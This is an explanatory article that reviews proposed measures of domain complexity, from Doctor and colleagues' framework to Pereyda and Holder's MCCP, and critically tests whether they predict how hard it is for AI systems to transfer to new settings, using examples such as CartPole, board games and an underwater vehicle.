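# Domain complexity as a predictor of how hard it is for an AI system to transfer

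## Domains, transfer and what a complexity measure is for

An AI system that works well in the setting where its developers built it often does worse elsewhere, as when a robot moves from a simulator to the physical world, a driving system from motorways to city streets, or a medical classifier from tidy benchmark data to noisy scans. Domain complexity is a number, or a set of numbers, meant to measure how difficult a setting is for any system working in it. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate it. The aim is to compare the old setting with the new and predict, before deployment, how much trouble the system will have.

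### An underwater vehicle

Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, argue for such a measure using the example of an autonomous underwater vehicle, whose planning software Wilson, McMahon and Aha described in 2014. Aha explains in *Goal Reasoning* (2018) that this type of software writes a list of actions and attaches to each one an expectation, which is the state the vehicle should be in afterwards. After each action, the software compares the expectation with the sensor readings. If they don't match (a "discrepancy"), it looks for an explanation and may then adopt a new goal and write a new plan.

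This worked in the simulator because a change in the readings always meant a real change in the vehicle's situation. At sea, sensors are noisy, and many different readings can correspond to what is, for the planner, the same situation. According to Doctor and colleagues, software built for the simulator therefore reports discrepancies constantly and can get stuck replanning while the vehicle freezes, drifts off course or loses contact with its users. The vehicle could carry out effectively no nontrivial task, whatever the mission.

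*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) describes the repair as a tolerance interval that the software carries forward from action to action, raising an alarm only when a reading falls outside it. Suppose the vehicle has between 40 and 42 units of fuel and the next leg should use 5. The expected range is then 35 to 37. A reading of 36.2 passes, whereas an exact expectation of 36 would have triggered another round of replanning. A reading of 33 still raises the alarm. All readings inside the interval now count as one state, so the planner works with a simpler world and its logic doesn't have to change.

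How much of this happened at sea is less clear than the story suggests. In an earlier version of the argument, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) write that a vehicle lowered off a ship "will have significant problems". The later version says that it "can" have them, though its conclusion still treats the endless replanning as something that happened. Aha, who worked on the software, mentions no failure at sea. He presents the intervals as a way to reduce false alarms and reports that the vehicle responded correctly in 25 simulated trials and then in six trials in calm water in Chesapeake Bay. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) credit the in-water tests to Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), whose abstract calls them "initial at-sea tests". The intervals therefore seem to have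 come some years before the sea trials, so the engineers more likely anticipated the noise than nearly lost a vehicle to it. The story illustrates the problem well, but it isn't a successful forecast, since no one reports having calculated the complexity of the simulator or the sea beforehand.

### The basic terms

A *domain* is a setting, with its possible situations, rules and data, in which an AI system performs one or more *tasks*. For example, the sea is a domain, and surveying a patch of seabed is a task in it. The AI system is the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions or answers. An image classifier is also an agent, and its policy turns pictures into labels. Developers train or build the system in the *source domain* (here the simulator) and then use it in the *target domain*.

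A *novelty* is an element of the target domain that was absent from the agent's training. What counts as a novelty depends on the agent's history, so a fishing net is a novelty for a vehicle that has trained only in open water but not for one that has trained among nets. Much of the work on domain complexity grew out of research on novelty, including the SAIL-ON programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

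Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity, which describes "the space of possibilities", from difficulty, which is the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. More broadly, difficulty is how badly a given system, or group of systems, does on a given task or change. A complex domain can contain easy tasks. A self-driving car's surroundings hold thousands of kinds of object and a chessboard holds very few, but if the car only has to roll forward one metre, and has a command for exactly that, its task is easier than playing chess.

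Some of a domain's complexity also depends on the agent. A rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but hardly at all to a robot bulldozer. Doctor and colleagues therefore separate *intrinsic* complexity, which does not depend on the agent, from *extrinsic* complexity, which depends on the agent's goals, skills and way of planning. They leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain must always be more difficult or are only more difficult on average. This is a large gap, because any forecast based on domain complexity depends on the link between complexity and difficulty.

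Other researchers blur the distinction. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives each of its benchmarks a "domain complexity" score between 0 and 1, and one of the score's three components is how much worse coordinating agents performed than a single agent. Such a score may summarize the results very well, but it can't forecast them because it is calculated partly from them. There may also be more than one kind of difficulty. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of tasks in which a system must discover a hidden rule, found signs that different measures of difficulty can rank the same tasks differently even for a single system. Anyone who forecasts difficulty therefore has to specify which measure they are forecasting.

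### Entropy and description length

Most of the proposed formulas draw on one of two ideas from information theory.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is, on average, in bits. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a sonar returns one of four signals. If all four are equally likely, H is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the signal. If one signal occurs 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits, because the signal is much easier to predict even though all four are still possible.

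*Description length* is the number of bits in the shortest description of an object. A thousand-digit string that repeats "01" can be described exactly by the much shorter instruction "write 01 five hundred times". A string recording a thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than the string itself. Policies can be measured the same way. "Always turn left" is short, while a table with an unrelated action for each of a thousand situations is long. The length depends somewhat on the language of the description, so comparisons are fair only if the language stays fixed.

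The two measures can give different results. The repeating string is half zeros and half ones, so entropy calculated from the frequencies of single digits is one bit per digit, the same as for the coin tosses, and does not reflect the pattern. A domain can likewise look complex on one measure and simple on the other.

### What "transfer loss" means

Transfer loss is how much worse a system does in the target domain than some baseline, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, an agent scores 90 out of 100 in its source domain and 60 in the target. A second agent, with the same design and amount of training, trains in the target from the start and scores 75 there. The first agent's transfer loss is 30 points if the baseline is its own source score, and 15 if the baseline is the second agent's score.

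The first agent scores 30 points lower in the target domain than in its home domain, and 15 points lower than the agent that trained in the target. If an untrained agent scores 40 in the target and the best human expert scores 95, the first agent is also 20 points above the untrained agent and 35 below the expert. A paper could report any of these four differences as the result of transfer.

The first two baselines fit together in a useful way:

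90 − 60 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 60)

Of the 30 points lost, 15 are lost because the target is harder even for an agent that trained there, and the other 15 because this agent trained elsewhere. More data from the target should help with the second loss but do little for the first, which needs a better design, more training or a more modest task.

The split requires both domains to use the same scoring scale. Otherwise, the drop from 90 to 75 may only reflect stricter marking. The split also depends on how much training the second agent gets. If it had ten times as much and reached 85, the split would be 5 and 25, though neither domain had changed. The second part can also be negative. An agent from a broad and varied source might score 80 in the target, 5 more than the local agent.

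A natural hypothesis is that complexity predicts the first part and *domain distance*, a measure of how different two domains are regardless of how complex each is, predicts the second. An agent trained in the target domain has not had to transfer, so distance should not hurt it, and any remaining difficulty comes from the domain itself. Doctor and colleagues describe one way a domain's complexity could cause such difficulty. Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves in a game by sampling possible continuations, and as the number of positions and moves grows, the sample becomes more likely to miss the best lines of play. This would happen to any agent using the method, whichever domain it was developed in.

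There is some evidence that all agents share part of the loss. *NatureBench* (2026) tested whether ten AI coding agents could match results published in *Nature* family journals, across six scientific domains. The agents' consensus success rate ranged from 60.0% in relational reasoning down to 17.9% in biomedical modelling, and each agent's ranking of the domains agreed closely with the common one (rank correlations from 0.71 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order). Some domains seem to be harder for all the agents, but this does not establish that complexity is the reason. If the agents learned from much the same data, they would share the same gaps, and the domains' distance from that data would produce the same ranking.

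Other evidence points the opposite way. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) compared a language model's generalization gap in nine planning domains with the number of action types and predicates (the basic facts that can be true or false) in each domain. Rovers, with 9 actions and 26 predicates, had a middling gap of 50.5 percentage points, while Ferry, with 3 actions and 5 predicates, had a gap of 63.3. The correlation between action count and gap, calculated from the nine published pairs, is about −0.47. It would be positive if bigger domains tended to give bigger gaps, but nine domains are too few for a firm conclusion. The paper suggests that the gap depends on how the model's internal representation arranges the states. One could object that counting actions is a crude measure of complexity, or that a generalization gap is closer to the second part of the loss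 than to the first. Both objections are reasonable, but neither is evidence for the hypothesis, which remains unconfirmed.

### Who would use a forecast

Developers need the least from a complexity measure. A team whose vehicle works in simulation might have to choose between a calm bay, a busy harbour and the open sea for its next test, and it only needs a measure that ranks those sites correctly. A correct ranking is also enough for choosing where to train. Intuition can mislead in that choice. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment, tested them in others, and found that realism did not explain how well they transferred. Agents trained in ALFWorld, a simulation of realistic household tasks, transferred worst.

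Evaluators, who build the tests, would use a forecast to decide which tasks to include. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tasks that are too easy can encourage overfitting, while impossible ones give little useful feedback. A forecast for a whole domain may be too coarse for choosing tasks. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, the domain label explained 9.6% of the variation between cases for the strongest models, while a profile of what made each case complex explained 18.6%.

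A regulator needs more than a ranking of domains. Doctor and colleagues point to a 2017 survey of methods for autonomous driving that covered only motorways and eight simple manoeuvres, such as changing lanes. If a company has shown that its car is safe under those conditions, the regulator must decide whether to extend the approval to city streets or require fresh trials there first. To base that decision on a forecast, the regulator would need an estimate of the loss in performance, with a margin of error. Underestimating the loss is also much worse than overestimating it, because it could lead to a death rather than an unnecessary trial.

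### Four views of what to measure

Doctor and colleagues start with the domain itself and describe its possibilities by their dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. Pereyda and Holder (2020) measure a domain's complexity by the length of the shortest description of an agent that can reach a given level of performance in it. A third view is that the target's complexity matters less than its distance from the source. A fourth is that it is best to test systems on a sample of tasks from the target and measure the difficulty directly, which requires access to the target before deployment.

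## Complexity as a property of the domain

Doctor and colleagues want a measure of a domain's complexity that does not depend on the agent. If the measure needs no results from any agent, developers can calculate it before they build one, while the design is still easy to change. For example, a team that knows how fast the number of possible move sequences in a game grows can build expert knowledge into the search from the start.

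A measure based only on the domain also avoids the circularity of predicting agents' results from scores that already include them, and it could provide a common scale for domains that no single agent handles. For example, few systems both balance poles and sort photographs, so comparing those domains through agents' scores is awkward, but researchers can count the possibilities in each.

The underwater vehicle shows a limit of this idea. Its repair changed the software but not the sea, so a measure of the sea alone could not distinguish the version of the vehicle that copes from the one that doesn't. Doctor and colleagues accept this limit and keep both the intrinsic and extrinsic parts, arguing that either alone would give a skewed picture.

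### Two parts and six "spaces"

One of the two components of the intrinsic part is the *environment space*, which is everything in the domain: objects, other agents, the relations between them, and the rules. This list follows the types of novelty that the SAIL-ON teams defined. A simple underwater simulator might contain one kind of fish that always swims straight ahead, while a richer one has hundreds of species that school, chase and eat each other. Rules make the space smaller. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player can't place an X on top of an O.

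The *task solution space* covers the ways of completing a particular task. If a maze grows from two paths to ten and only one is correct, this space becomes more complex, but if all ten lead to the exit, the maze is no harder than before. The complexity of the environment and the complexity of the task can change in opposite directions. Adding a boulder to the maze makes the environment more complex, but it may make the task simpler by blocking a wrong turn.

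The extrinsic part has four components. The *performance space* is how the agent is scored, such as by the time a vehicle takes to get from one point to another. The *goal space* is the set of goals the agent might pursue, the *planning space* is the set of plans it could generate, and the *skills space* covers its body and software.

"Intrinsic" therefore means independent of the agent but not of the task. This independence is incomplete, because the actions available in a domain depend partly on the agent's design. The one-metre drive is a single step only for a car that has a command for it, and a car that must control the throttle and brake faces a different task solution space. The framework calls for a value for each space that applies, but none of the case studies gives values for all six. Instead, they report measures of dimensionality, sparsity and diversity.

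### Dimensionality

Dimensionality is the size of the problem. For games, Doctor and colleagues borrow two measures from the study of board games and put both on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means ten times as many possibilities. *State-space complexity* is the logarithm of the number of positions that players can reach from the start. On a board with n cells where two players take turns to add a mark, the approximate number is

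positions = Σᵢ C(n, ⌈i/2⌉) × C(n − ⌈i/2⌉, ⌊i/2⌋)

Here i is the number of moves so far, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of n, and the brackets round i/2 up for the first player and down for the second. After two moves in tic-tac-toe there are 9 × 8 = 72 positions. Adding up the positions after each of the nine moves gives 6,045, which is about 3.8 on the log scale (the paper gives it as 3). The total is slightly too high because it includes some positions where play continued after a win.

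*Game-tree complexity* is about the number of ways a game can unfold. If a player has b moves to choose from at a typical turn and an average game lasts d turns, the estimate is

log₁₀(bᵈ) = d × log₁₀ b

In tic-tac-toe the number of available moves falls by one each turn, so the calculation multiplies 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1, which gives 362,880 sequences, and the paper lists the value as 5. Qubic, which is tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, is given 30 for its state space and 34 for its game tree. Doctor and colleagues classify the state space as intrinsic and the game tree as extrinsic, because the length of an average game depends on who is playing.

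CartPole is their most detailed example. A pole stands on a cart, joined by a hinge, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Four variables describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four are continuous, so the first step is to divide each into a limited number of values. With 100 values for each position or angle and 10 for each velocity, the number of states is

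100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 10⁶

The state-space complexity is therefore 6. The game tree has two possible pushes at each of up to 100 time steps, which gives 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 30.4 on the log scale.

In the 3D version the cart moves across a floor, the pole can fall in any direction, and balls fly around. With the same way of dividing the variables and a single ball, the count is:

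| Part of the state | Number of values | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position, 2 coordinates | 100² | 4 |
| Cart velocity, 2 components | 10² | 2 |
| Pole angle, 3 angles | 100³ | 6 |
| Pole angular velocity, 3 components | 10³ | 3 |
| Ball position, 3 coordinates | 100³ | 6 |
| Ball velocity, 3 components | 10³ | 3 |
| Total | 10²⁴ | 24 |

The 3D version has four possible pushes, and its game tree comes to 60.3. Half of the rise from 6 to 24 comes from the ball. The total would be 15 without the ball and 51 with four balls, which the domain allows. Each ball adds 9 points even if it never comes near the cart.

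The largest game tree belongs to a task in Polycraft World, a modified version of Minecraft. The agent has to make a pogo stick by cutting down trees, mining, trading with two other characters and tapping rubber, while a rival competes for the same materials. The task has an estimated 1.2 × 10⁶⁰ states, or 60.1 on the log scale. With 43 possible actions per step and about 500 steps in a typical successful run, the size of the game tree on the same scale is 500 × log₁₀ 43 = 816.7.

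Common estimates for the game tree are about 123 for chess and 505 for Go, so making a pogo stick seems to be far more complex than either. This is mainly because the run is long and nearly every step allows dozens of irrelevant actions. A better agent that finished in 250 steps would halve the pogo stick figure. The calculation also leaves out a teleport command, which would add as many as 1,292 actions, one for each place in the arena. Including it would raise the figure to about 1,563 for runs of the same length, yet teleporting makes the task easier because the agent no longer has to walk.

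The paper also defines a *game-space complexity*, which is closer to the problem of transfer. For CartPole, it counts every version of the game that an agent might meet, with different masses, pole lengths, gravity and so on. There are 10⁸ such versions, each with 10⁶ starting states, which makes 10¹⁴ combinations and a complexity of 14. This value can't be compared with the 65.0 given for the pogo-stick task, where the same name means the number of states times the maximum number of steps times the number of actions.

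### How finely to divide the values

Doctor and colleagues call the precision of the CartPole variables "somewhat arbitrary", but they offer a guideline. An agent that only knows whether the cart is on the left, in the middle or on the right may be unable to balance the pole, while recording the position to a thousandth of a unit adds states that make no practical difference. The guideline is sensible, but anyone who uses it to count the states must already know what a controller needs in order to do the task.

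The number of values assigned to each variable has a large effect on the result. The same paper divides every variable into 256 values when it calculates the entropy of CartPole. Using 256 in the state count as well would raise ordinary CartPole from 6 to 9.6 and the 3D version from 24 to 38.5. The 3D version still scores higher, but only because both counts use the same precision. With just three values for each of its sixteen variables, the 3D version would score 7.6, less than the 9.6 for ordinary CartPole with 256 values per variable.

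Image collections have the same problem. For these, the paper uses

D = log₁₀(pixels × channels × classes × pixel values × images)

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, scores about 9.0, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, scores 11.67. But the MNIST score is calculated with two possible values per pixel, black or white, while the CIFAR-10 score is calculated with 256 levels of brightness. MNIST images also have 256 levels of grey, and the paper uses them when it calculates entropy. If this score used them too, MNIST would score 11.1, and most of the gap between the two datasets would disappear.

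A more serious problem is that the image and CartPole formulas measure different things. For CartPole, the paper multiplies together the number of values that each variable can take, which gives the number of possible states. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the same method would give 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures, or about 7,400 on the log scale. The paper gets its published 11.67 by multiplying the number of pixels by the number of levels. That figure is therefore not on the same scale as CartPole's 6, although comparing fields is one of the main reasons for having such a measure. The formula also includes the number of images, so doubling the collection would raise its complexity by 0.3, even though more examples usually make learning easier.

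### Sparsity

Sparsity is about how rare success is, or how thinly the useful information is spread. The paper's general formula for it is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. Sort N values from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, and call their total T. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / T) × (N − k + ½) / N

If four people have one coin each, the Gini index, G, is 0. If one of them has all four coins, G is 0.75, and in a larger group it would be closer to 1. A high value means that a few elements account for nearly all of the total. Hurley and Rickard compared measures of sparsity in 2009 and found that only the Gini index and one other met all six of their conditions. One condition is that adding the same large amount to every value must lower the sparsity. That makes sense for wealth but is odd for pictures, because brightening a photograph would lower its Gini index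 without changing what it shows.

Doctor and colleagues mostly measure the complexity of domains with actions by the share of action sequences that succeed. In CartPole, they first find that the pole can survive 9.37 pushes in the same direction. They then treat each push as one step towards or away from failure, and use random sampling to estimate the share of sequences that keep the pole up for 200 steps. This share is 11.71% for CartPole and 5.4% for the 3D version.

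The pogo-stick task is too large for this calculation, so the paper does it for a tiny part of the task. The agent stands 12 moves from a tree and has to walk there and chop it. It can make the 12 moves in 792 different orders, but there are 43¹³ possible sequences of 13 actions, so the share that succeeds is 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The share is this small even though the task is very easy for an agent that knows where the tree is and can walk to it. It is the chance that an agent acting at random succeeds, and it may be a poor guide to how hard the task is for an agent that can plan.

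The case studies also differ in what a high value means:

| Domain | What the sparsity value is | Value | Sparser when the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Share of sequences that succeed | 0.1171 | lower |
| CartPole | Gini index of trained agents' scores | 0.092 | higher |
| Pogo stick (simplified) | Share of sequences that succeed | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | lower |
| Monopoly | Chance of winning | 0 to 0.25 | lower |
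| MNIST | Share of background pixels | 0.813 | higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index of pixel brightness | 0.237 | higher |
| Iris (flower measurements) | Gini index of each measurement | 0.039 to 0.209 | higher |

For MNIST, the printed formula actually gives the share of ink, but the values are clearly the share of background.

The two methods of measuring sparsity contradict each other in CartPole. Doctor and colleagues trained about 1,400 agents on the ordinary version and about 1,400 on the 3D version. The Gini index of the agents' scores was 0.092 for the ordinary version and 0.026 for the 3D one. Both sparsity values are lower in 3D, but a lower share of successful sequences means that success is rarer, whereas a lower Gini index means that the agents' scores are more equal. Scores can be equal because every agent does well or because every agent does badly. For example, the index would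 be 0 if all 1,400 agents dropped the pole at the same moment. The Gini index also depends on results from trained agents, so it isn't an intrinsic measure.

### Diversity

Diversity is about how hard it is to summarise a domain. The paper lists several ways to measure it, including variance, the average distance between types of element and the number of distinct attributes, but the case studies use only entropy. To compare domains with different numbers of outcomes, Doctor and colleagues divide the entropy, H, by its highest possible value:

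H(normalised) = H / log₂ N

N is the number of possible outcomes, and the result lies between 0 and 1. The sonar from the earlier example scores 1 when its four signals are equally likely and 0.12 when one is far more likely than the others.

The paper interprets this number in three incompatible ways. One passage equates more entropy with more complexity. A later one states that lower entropy means higher diversity, then adds that diversity is highest when the normalised entropy is near 0.5. By that last rule, MNIST (0.09) counts as low in diversity because nearly all its pixels are black or white, and CIFAR-10 (0.925) does too because its brightness values are so evenly spread.

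For Monopoly, the paper takes high entropy as a sign of high complexity, the opposite of its rule for the photographs. Four equally good players each have a 25% chance of winning, which gives a normalised entropy of 1.0. If one player has a strategy that wins 80% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.52. Under the rule for the photographs, Monopoly would have almost no diversity between equal players and almost the maximum once someone had found a winning strategy. Tic-tac-toe, at 0.396, would be more diverse than MNIST, CIFAR-10 or the pogo-stick task, which scores 0.870.

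Treating higher entropy as more complex throughout would be simpler. Pereyda and Holder, who also co-wrote the framework, do this for images in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* (2022). The order of the case studies would then be Monopoly, CIFAR-10, the pogo stick, tic-tac-toe and MNIST, which is much closer to what most people would expect.

Even with a consistent direction, the probabilities would refer to different things in different domains. In Monopoly they are the players' chances of winning, so four people drawing straws would also score 1.0. In the image collections they are the frequencies of different brightness levels. In the pogo-stick task they are shares of a written description. Each trader takes 86 units of information to describe, mostly because it carries an inventory, while a tree takes three. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that this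 description is subjective and suggest checking whether each element's share matches its importance, which would help but would still require someone to judge that importance.

### CartPole under heavy gravity

Doctor and colleagues' case studies include a version of CartPole that is identical to the original except that gravity is 250 m/s² instead of 9.8. They report from earlier experiments that this change roughly halves the average performance of a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each action is). This allows a direct check on a measure of complexity, which should also change noticeably between the two versions if it is useful.

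| | Gravity 9.8 | Gravity 250 |
|---|---|---|
| State-space complexity | 6 | 6 |
| Share of sequences that succeed | 0.1171 | 0.1118 |
| Gini index of trained agents' scores | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| Entropy of the state variables, in bits | 20.556 | 17.626 |

The state count doesn't change, because the variables and their possible values are the same. The share of successful sequences falls by less than 5%. Entropy, calculated here from 20,000 samples of random play and not normalised, falls by 14%. If higher entropy means more complexity, the changed version is less complex than the original, even though it halves the agent's performance.

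The small change in the success share probably comes from how the paper calculates it. Gravity affects the calculation only through the number of pushes in one direction that the pole withstands, which barely changes, from 9.37 to 9.22. The calculation then treats each push as one step towards or away from failure, so a push to the left exactly cancels a push to the right. A real leaning pole keeps falling faster by itself, and strong gravity makes this much worse. This effect makes the task harder, but the calculation leaves it out.

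In defence of the measures, the paper doesn't make clear what the agent's drop in performance is relative to. If the agent trained at normal gravity and was then tested under stronger gravity, some of the loss may come from the change itself, which intrinsic complexity is not supposed to measure. If it trained under strong gravity from the start, the domain is harder and the measures failed to detect it. In either case, a developer couldn't have predicted the loss from the measures. The same problem arises with the force of each push in CartPole, which, like gravity, can change without changing the number of states. Pereyda and Holder, who base their measure on the size of the neural network that a task requires, found that CartPole became more complex as they raised this force from 1 to 20.

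The paper compares its three kinds of measure with a known fall in performance in only one case, and the measures did not predict the fall. That comparison covers one domain and one altered parameter, so it can't show that the measures always fail.

### Counting positions and solving games

Researchers have *solved* a board game when they know the result of perfect play and have a strategy that achieves it. In *Solving games*, Heule and Rothkrantz checked whether state-space and game-tree complexity could explain which games researchers had solved. They found no clear relation in the eight games they examined.

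Qubic, with about 10³⁰ positions, was solved in 1980. Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, has only about 10¹² positions and a slightly smaller game tree, yet it was not solved until 2003. The solution for Qubic needed stored moves for only 2,929 positions, while the one for awari needed about 889 billion. Symmetry explains part of the difference. A Qubic board has 192 symmetries, which reduce the 249,984 ways to play the first three moves to seven, whereas awari has only one symmetry.

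Among the six games with a known solution size, those with larger state spaces tended to have smaller solutions (a rank correlation of about −0.75, calculated from the published figures). This doesn't mean that size makes a game easier, because a game with 10¹⁰⁵ positions can only be on a list of solved games if it happens to have a short solution. Chess and Go are not on the list. A small count is more informative than a large one. Heule and Rothkrantz suggest that elementary methods are enough for any game with fewer than about 10¹⁰ positions or a game tree below about 10²⁰. Above those sizes, the outcome depends on whether the game has structure that a solver can exploit.

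In an earlier survey, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that *decision complexity* matters more than the number of positions. Decision complexity is the size of the smallest tree of moves that proves the result of a game. Doctor and colleagues describe this measure but don't calculate it for any of their domains. Calculating it would be hard because finding the smallest proof usually means solving the game first, so the measure usually isn't available in advance.

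Solving a game also differs from playing it well, and even more from transferring between games. Still, researchers had decades of careful counts and a clear record of success in solving games, and the counts explained little of that success.

### One number or several

In the 2022 version of the framework, Doctor and colleagues proposed to express complexity as "a final, single value". The longer paper of December 2023 drops this idea, arguing that every measure of complexity loses information by compressing it into one number, so no single measure will suit every purpose. With several measures, a researcher can choose the one that fits the context, and together they give a fuller picture of the domain.

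Keeping the measures separate works well for describing a domain, but a forecast needs a rule for combining them, or at least for deciding which one to trust when they disagree. Under heavy gravity, for example, one measure stays the same, another moves slightly towards "harder" and a third moves towards "easier". Without a rule set in advance, someone who has seen the agent's results can always pick a measure that fits them.

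The obvious way to test whether domain complexity predicts transfer difficulty is to fix the measures, the precision of the variables and the weights beforehand, and then check the forecast against the results. Doctor and colleagues calculate complexity values for their domains but do not test them against transfer failures. They list the link between complexity and difficulty as their first open question, and add that designing experiments to test such general claims is itself a promising area for research.

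## Complexity as what a successful agent must contain

The length of a domain's description can be a poor guide to how much an agent has to know to do well in it. The rules of Go fit on a single page, but the programs that play it best rely on neural networks with millions of parameters. A game with a thousand pages of rules could still be trivial if pressing the left button always won. Some researchers instead measure a domain's complexity by the size of the smallest agent that can master it.

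### From describing environments to describing agents

The approach grew out of attempts to define machine intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Hutter defined an agent's *universal intelligence* as its total score over every environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is its expected score in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the description length of μ as a computer program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with a 10-bit program. K measures the environment's complexity, but the formula uses it only to set the weights and does not imply that environments with longer programs are harder.

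Nobody can calculate this sum, because the list of environments is infinite and no general method finds the shortest program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a version that researchers could run. They generated random programs, turned each into an environment where an agent can act and earn rewards, and estimated its description length. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that this version required a hundred thousand environments. They add that random programs may not resemble any real problem, so developers can't tell from a low score what their agent is bad at.

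An environment's description length also includes details that don't matter to the agent, just as the state count for 3D CartPole includes balls that never come near the cart. Hernández-Orallo later considered instead the effort an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Building on this, Pereyda and Holder searched in 2018 for the smallest neural network that could reach 95% of the maximum score in a domain. In 2020 they criticised their own method because each value came from a single search that nobody could check and that might suit some domains better than others.

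### The smallest policy at every level

Their new definition covers every level of performance instead of a single threshold. In the notation of the 2025 paper it is

C(μ) = ∫₀¹ MDL(π_min(V, μ)) dV

V is a level of performance in the domain μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. π_min(V, μ) is the smallest policy that reaches that level, and MDL is the policy's minimum description length. The integral is the area under the curve of this length against performance.

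Suppose, in an invented domain, that a policy of 100 bytes is enough for any score up to 0.5, 1,000 bytes for any score up to 0.9, and 10,000 bytes for a perfect score. The complexity is then

0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,450 bytes

More than two thirds of the total comes from the last tenth of the scale. A second domain, where an agent needs 1,450 bytes to score anything, would have the same complexity. But a developer who is content with a score of 0.5 needs only 100 bytes in the first domain and 1,450 in the second. Pereyda and Holder sum over all levels because any single threshold, such as 90%, would be arbitrary. That is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but someone about to deploy a system usually has a required level, and for them the curve is more useful than the area under it.

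The definition also leaves out how hard the policy is to find. A policy that types a particular password of eight random letters takes only about 38 bits to describe, but an agent that has to discover the password faces 209 billion possibilities. This domain has very low complexity, yet almost every agent would fail in it. Pereyda and Holder argue that the search effort can be ignored if it is the same for all policies and domains, but the password example violates that condition.

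### Monte Carlo Cross Performance

Since no one can examine every policy, Pereyda and Holder estimate the curve from a random sample of neural networks. They call the method *Monte Carlo Cross Performance* (MCCP). It works as follows:

1. Draw networks at random from a fixed pool of designs that differ in their number of layers and nodes.
2. Train each network in the domain in the same way, for a fixed number of passes through the data or until it stops improving.
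3. Record the size and score of each network.
4. Divide the range of scores into thirty bins, and put each network in the bin for its score.
5. Keep the smallest network in each bin. If a bin is empty, use the average of its two neighbours, or a straight-line estimate if several bins are empty.
6. Add up the sizes across the bins to get the area under the curve, and rescale the results to compare domains.

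The size is the memory the network takes up. Its compressed size would be closer to a true description length, but Pereyda and Holder assume that networks of the same type all compress by about the same proportion, so compression wouldn't change the comparison. In 2020 they had fitted a straight line through all the results instead of picking the smallest network in each bin. That line describes the typical network at each level, which doesn't fit the definition.

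Using the smallest network in each bin makes the complexity estimate depend on sample size, because adding networks can lower the minimum but never raise it. A domain tested with 500 networks will therefore tend to look simpler than the same domain tested with 50, so comparisons are fair only when the samples are the same size.

### What happened in the tests

Pereyda and Holder began with five sets of images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of object) and CartPole, which they turned into an image-labelling task by recording a trained agent's choices. They found CIFAR-100 the most complex and CartPole the least. They then changed individual domains in ways that should make them harder or leave their difficulty the same, and in three of these tests they calculated the entropy too.

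| Change to the domain | MCCP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 subsets with more classes | rises, more and more slowly | not compared |
| CartPole, force of each push from 1 to 20 | rises | not compared |
| CartPole, gravity from 180 to 360 | rises | falls |
| MNIST with more and more noise | rises | rises, then levels off |
| MNIST with copies of its own images | stays the same | rises in proportion |

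For the first test, Pereyda and Holder trained 100 random networks on each subset of CIFAR-100. Part of the rise in complexity may come from the number of classes alone. A network that chooses between 100 classes needs ten times as many connections to its output layer as one that chooses between ten, so it is bigger even if the pictures are no harder to tell apart. An earlier test in the 2020 paper avoids this problem by keeping the number of classes at two. The task was to say which of two clouds of points a given point belonged to. The complexity fell as they moved the clouds apart, until the overlap was down to about 30%, and then stayed level.

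In the CartPole push test, the normal push force is 10. Stronger pushes make it easier to overcorrect, which is the main danger in this task, so the rise makes sense. However, each value comes from only 15 networks. If the calculation used thirty bins, at least half were empty and held an estimated value.

The gravity test is the most informative, since MCCP and entropy move in opposite directions. Pereyda and Holder raised gravity from 180 to 360 m/s² in steps of 9, a range in which earlier work had found that agents do worse. They used small networks, with one to three layers of up to 32 nodes, and trained them by trial and error for up to 10 million steps. MCCP rose with gravity, apart from two values at 300 that were too high because the sample had missed a smaller network. Pereyda and Holder also had a trained agent play 100 episodes at each setting and calculated the entropy of the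 four state variables. Entropy fell as gravity rose, as it had in the earlier comparison with gravity at 250. At least in this domain, the size of the agent predicts difficulty better than the variety of the states does.

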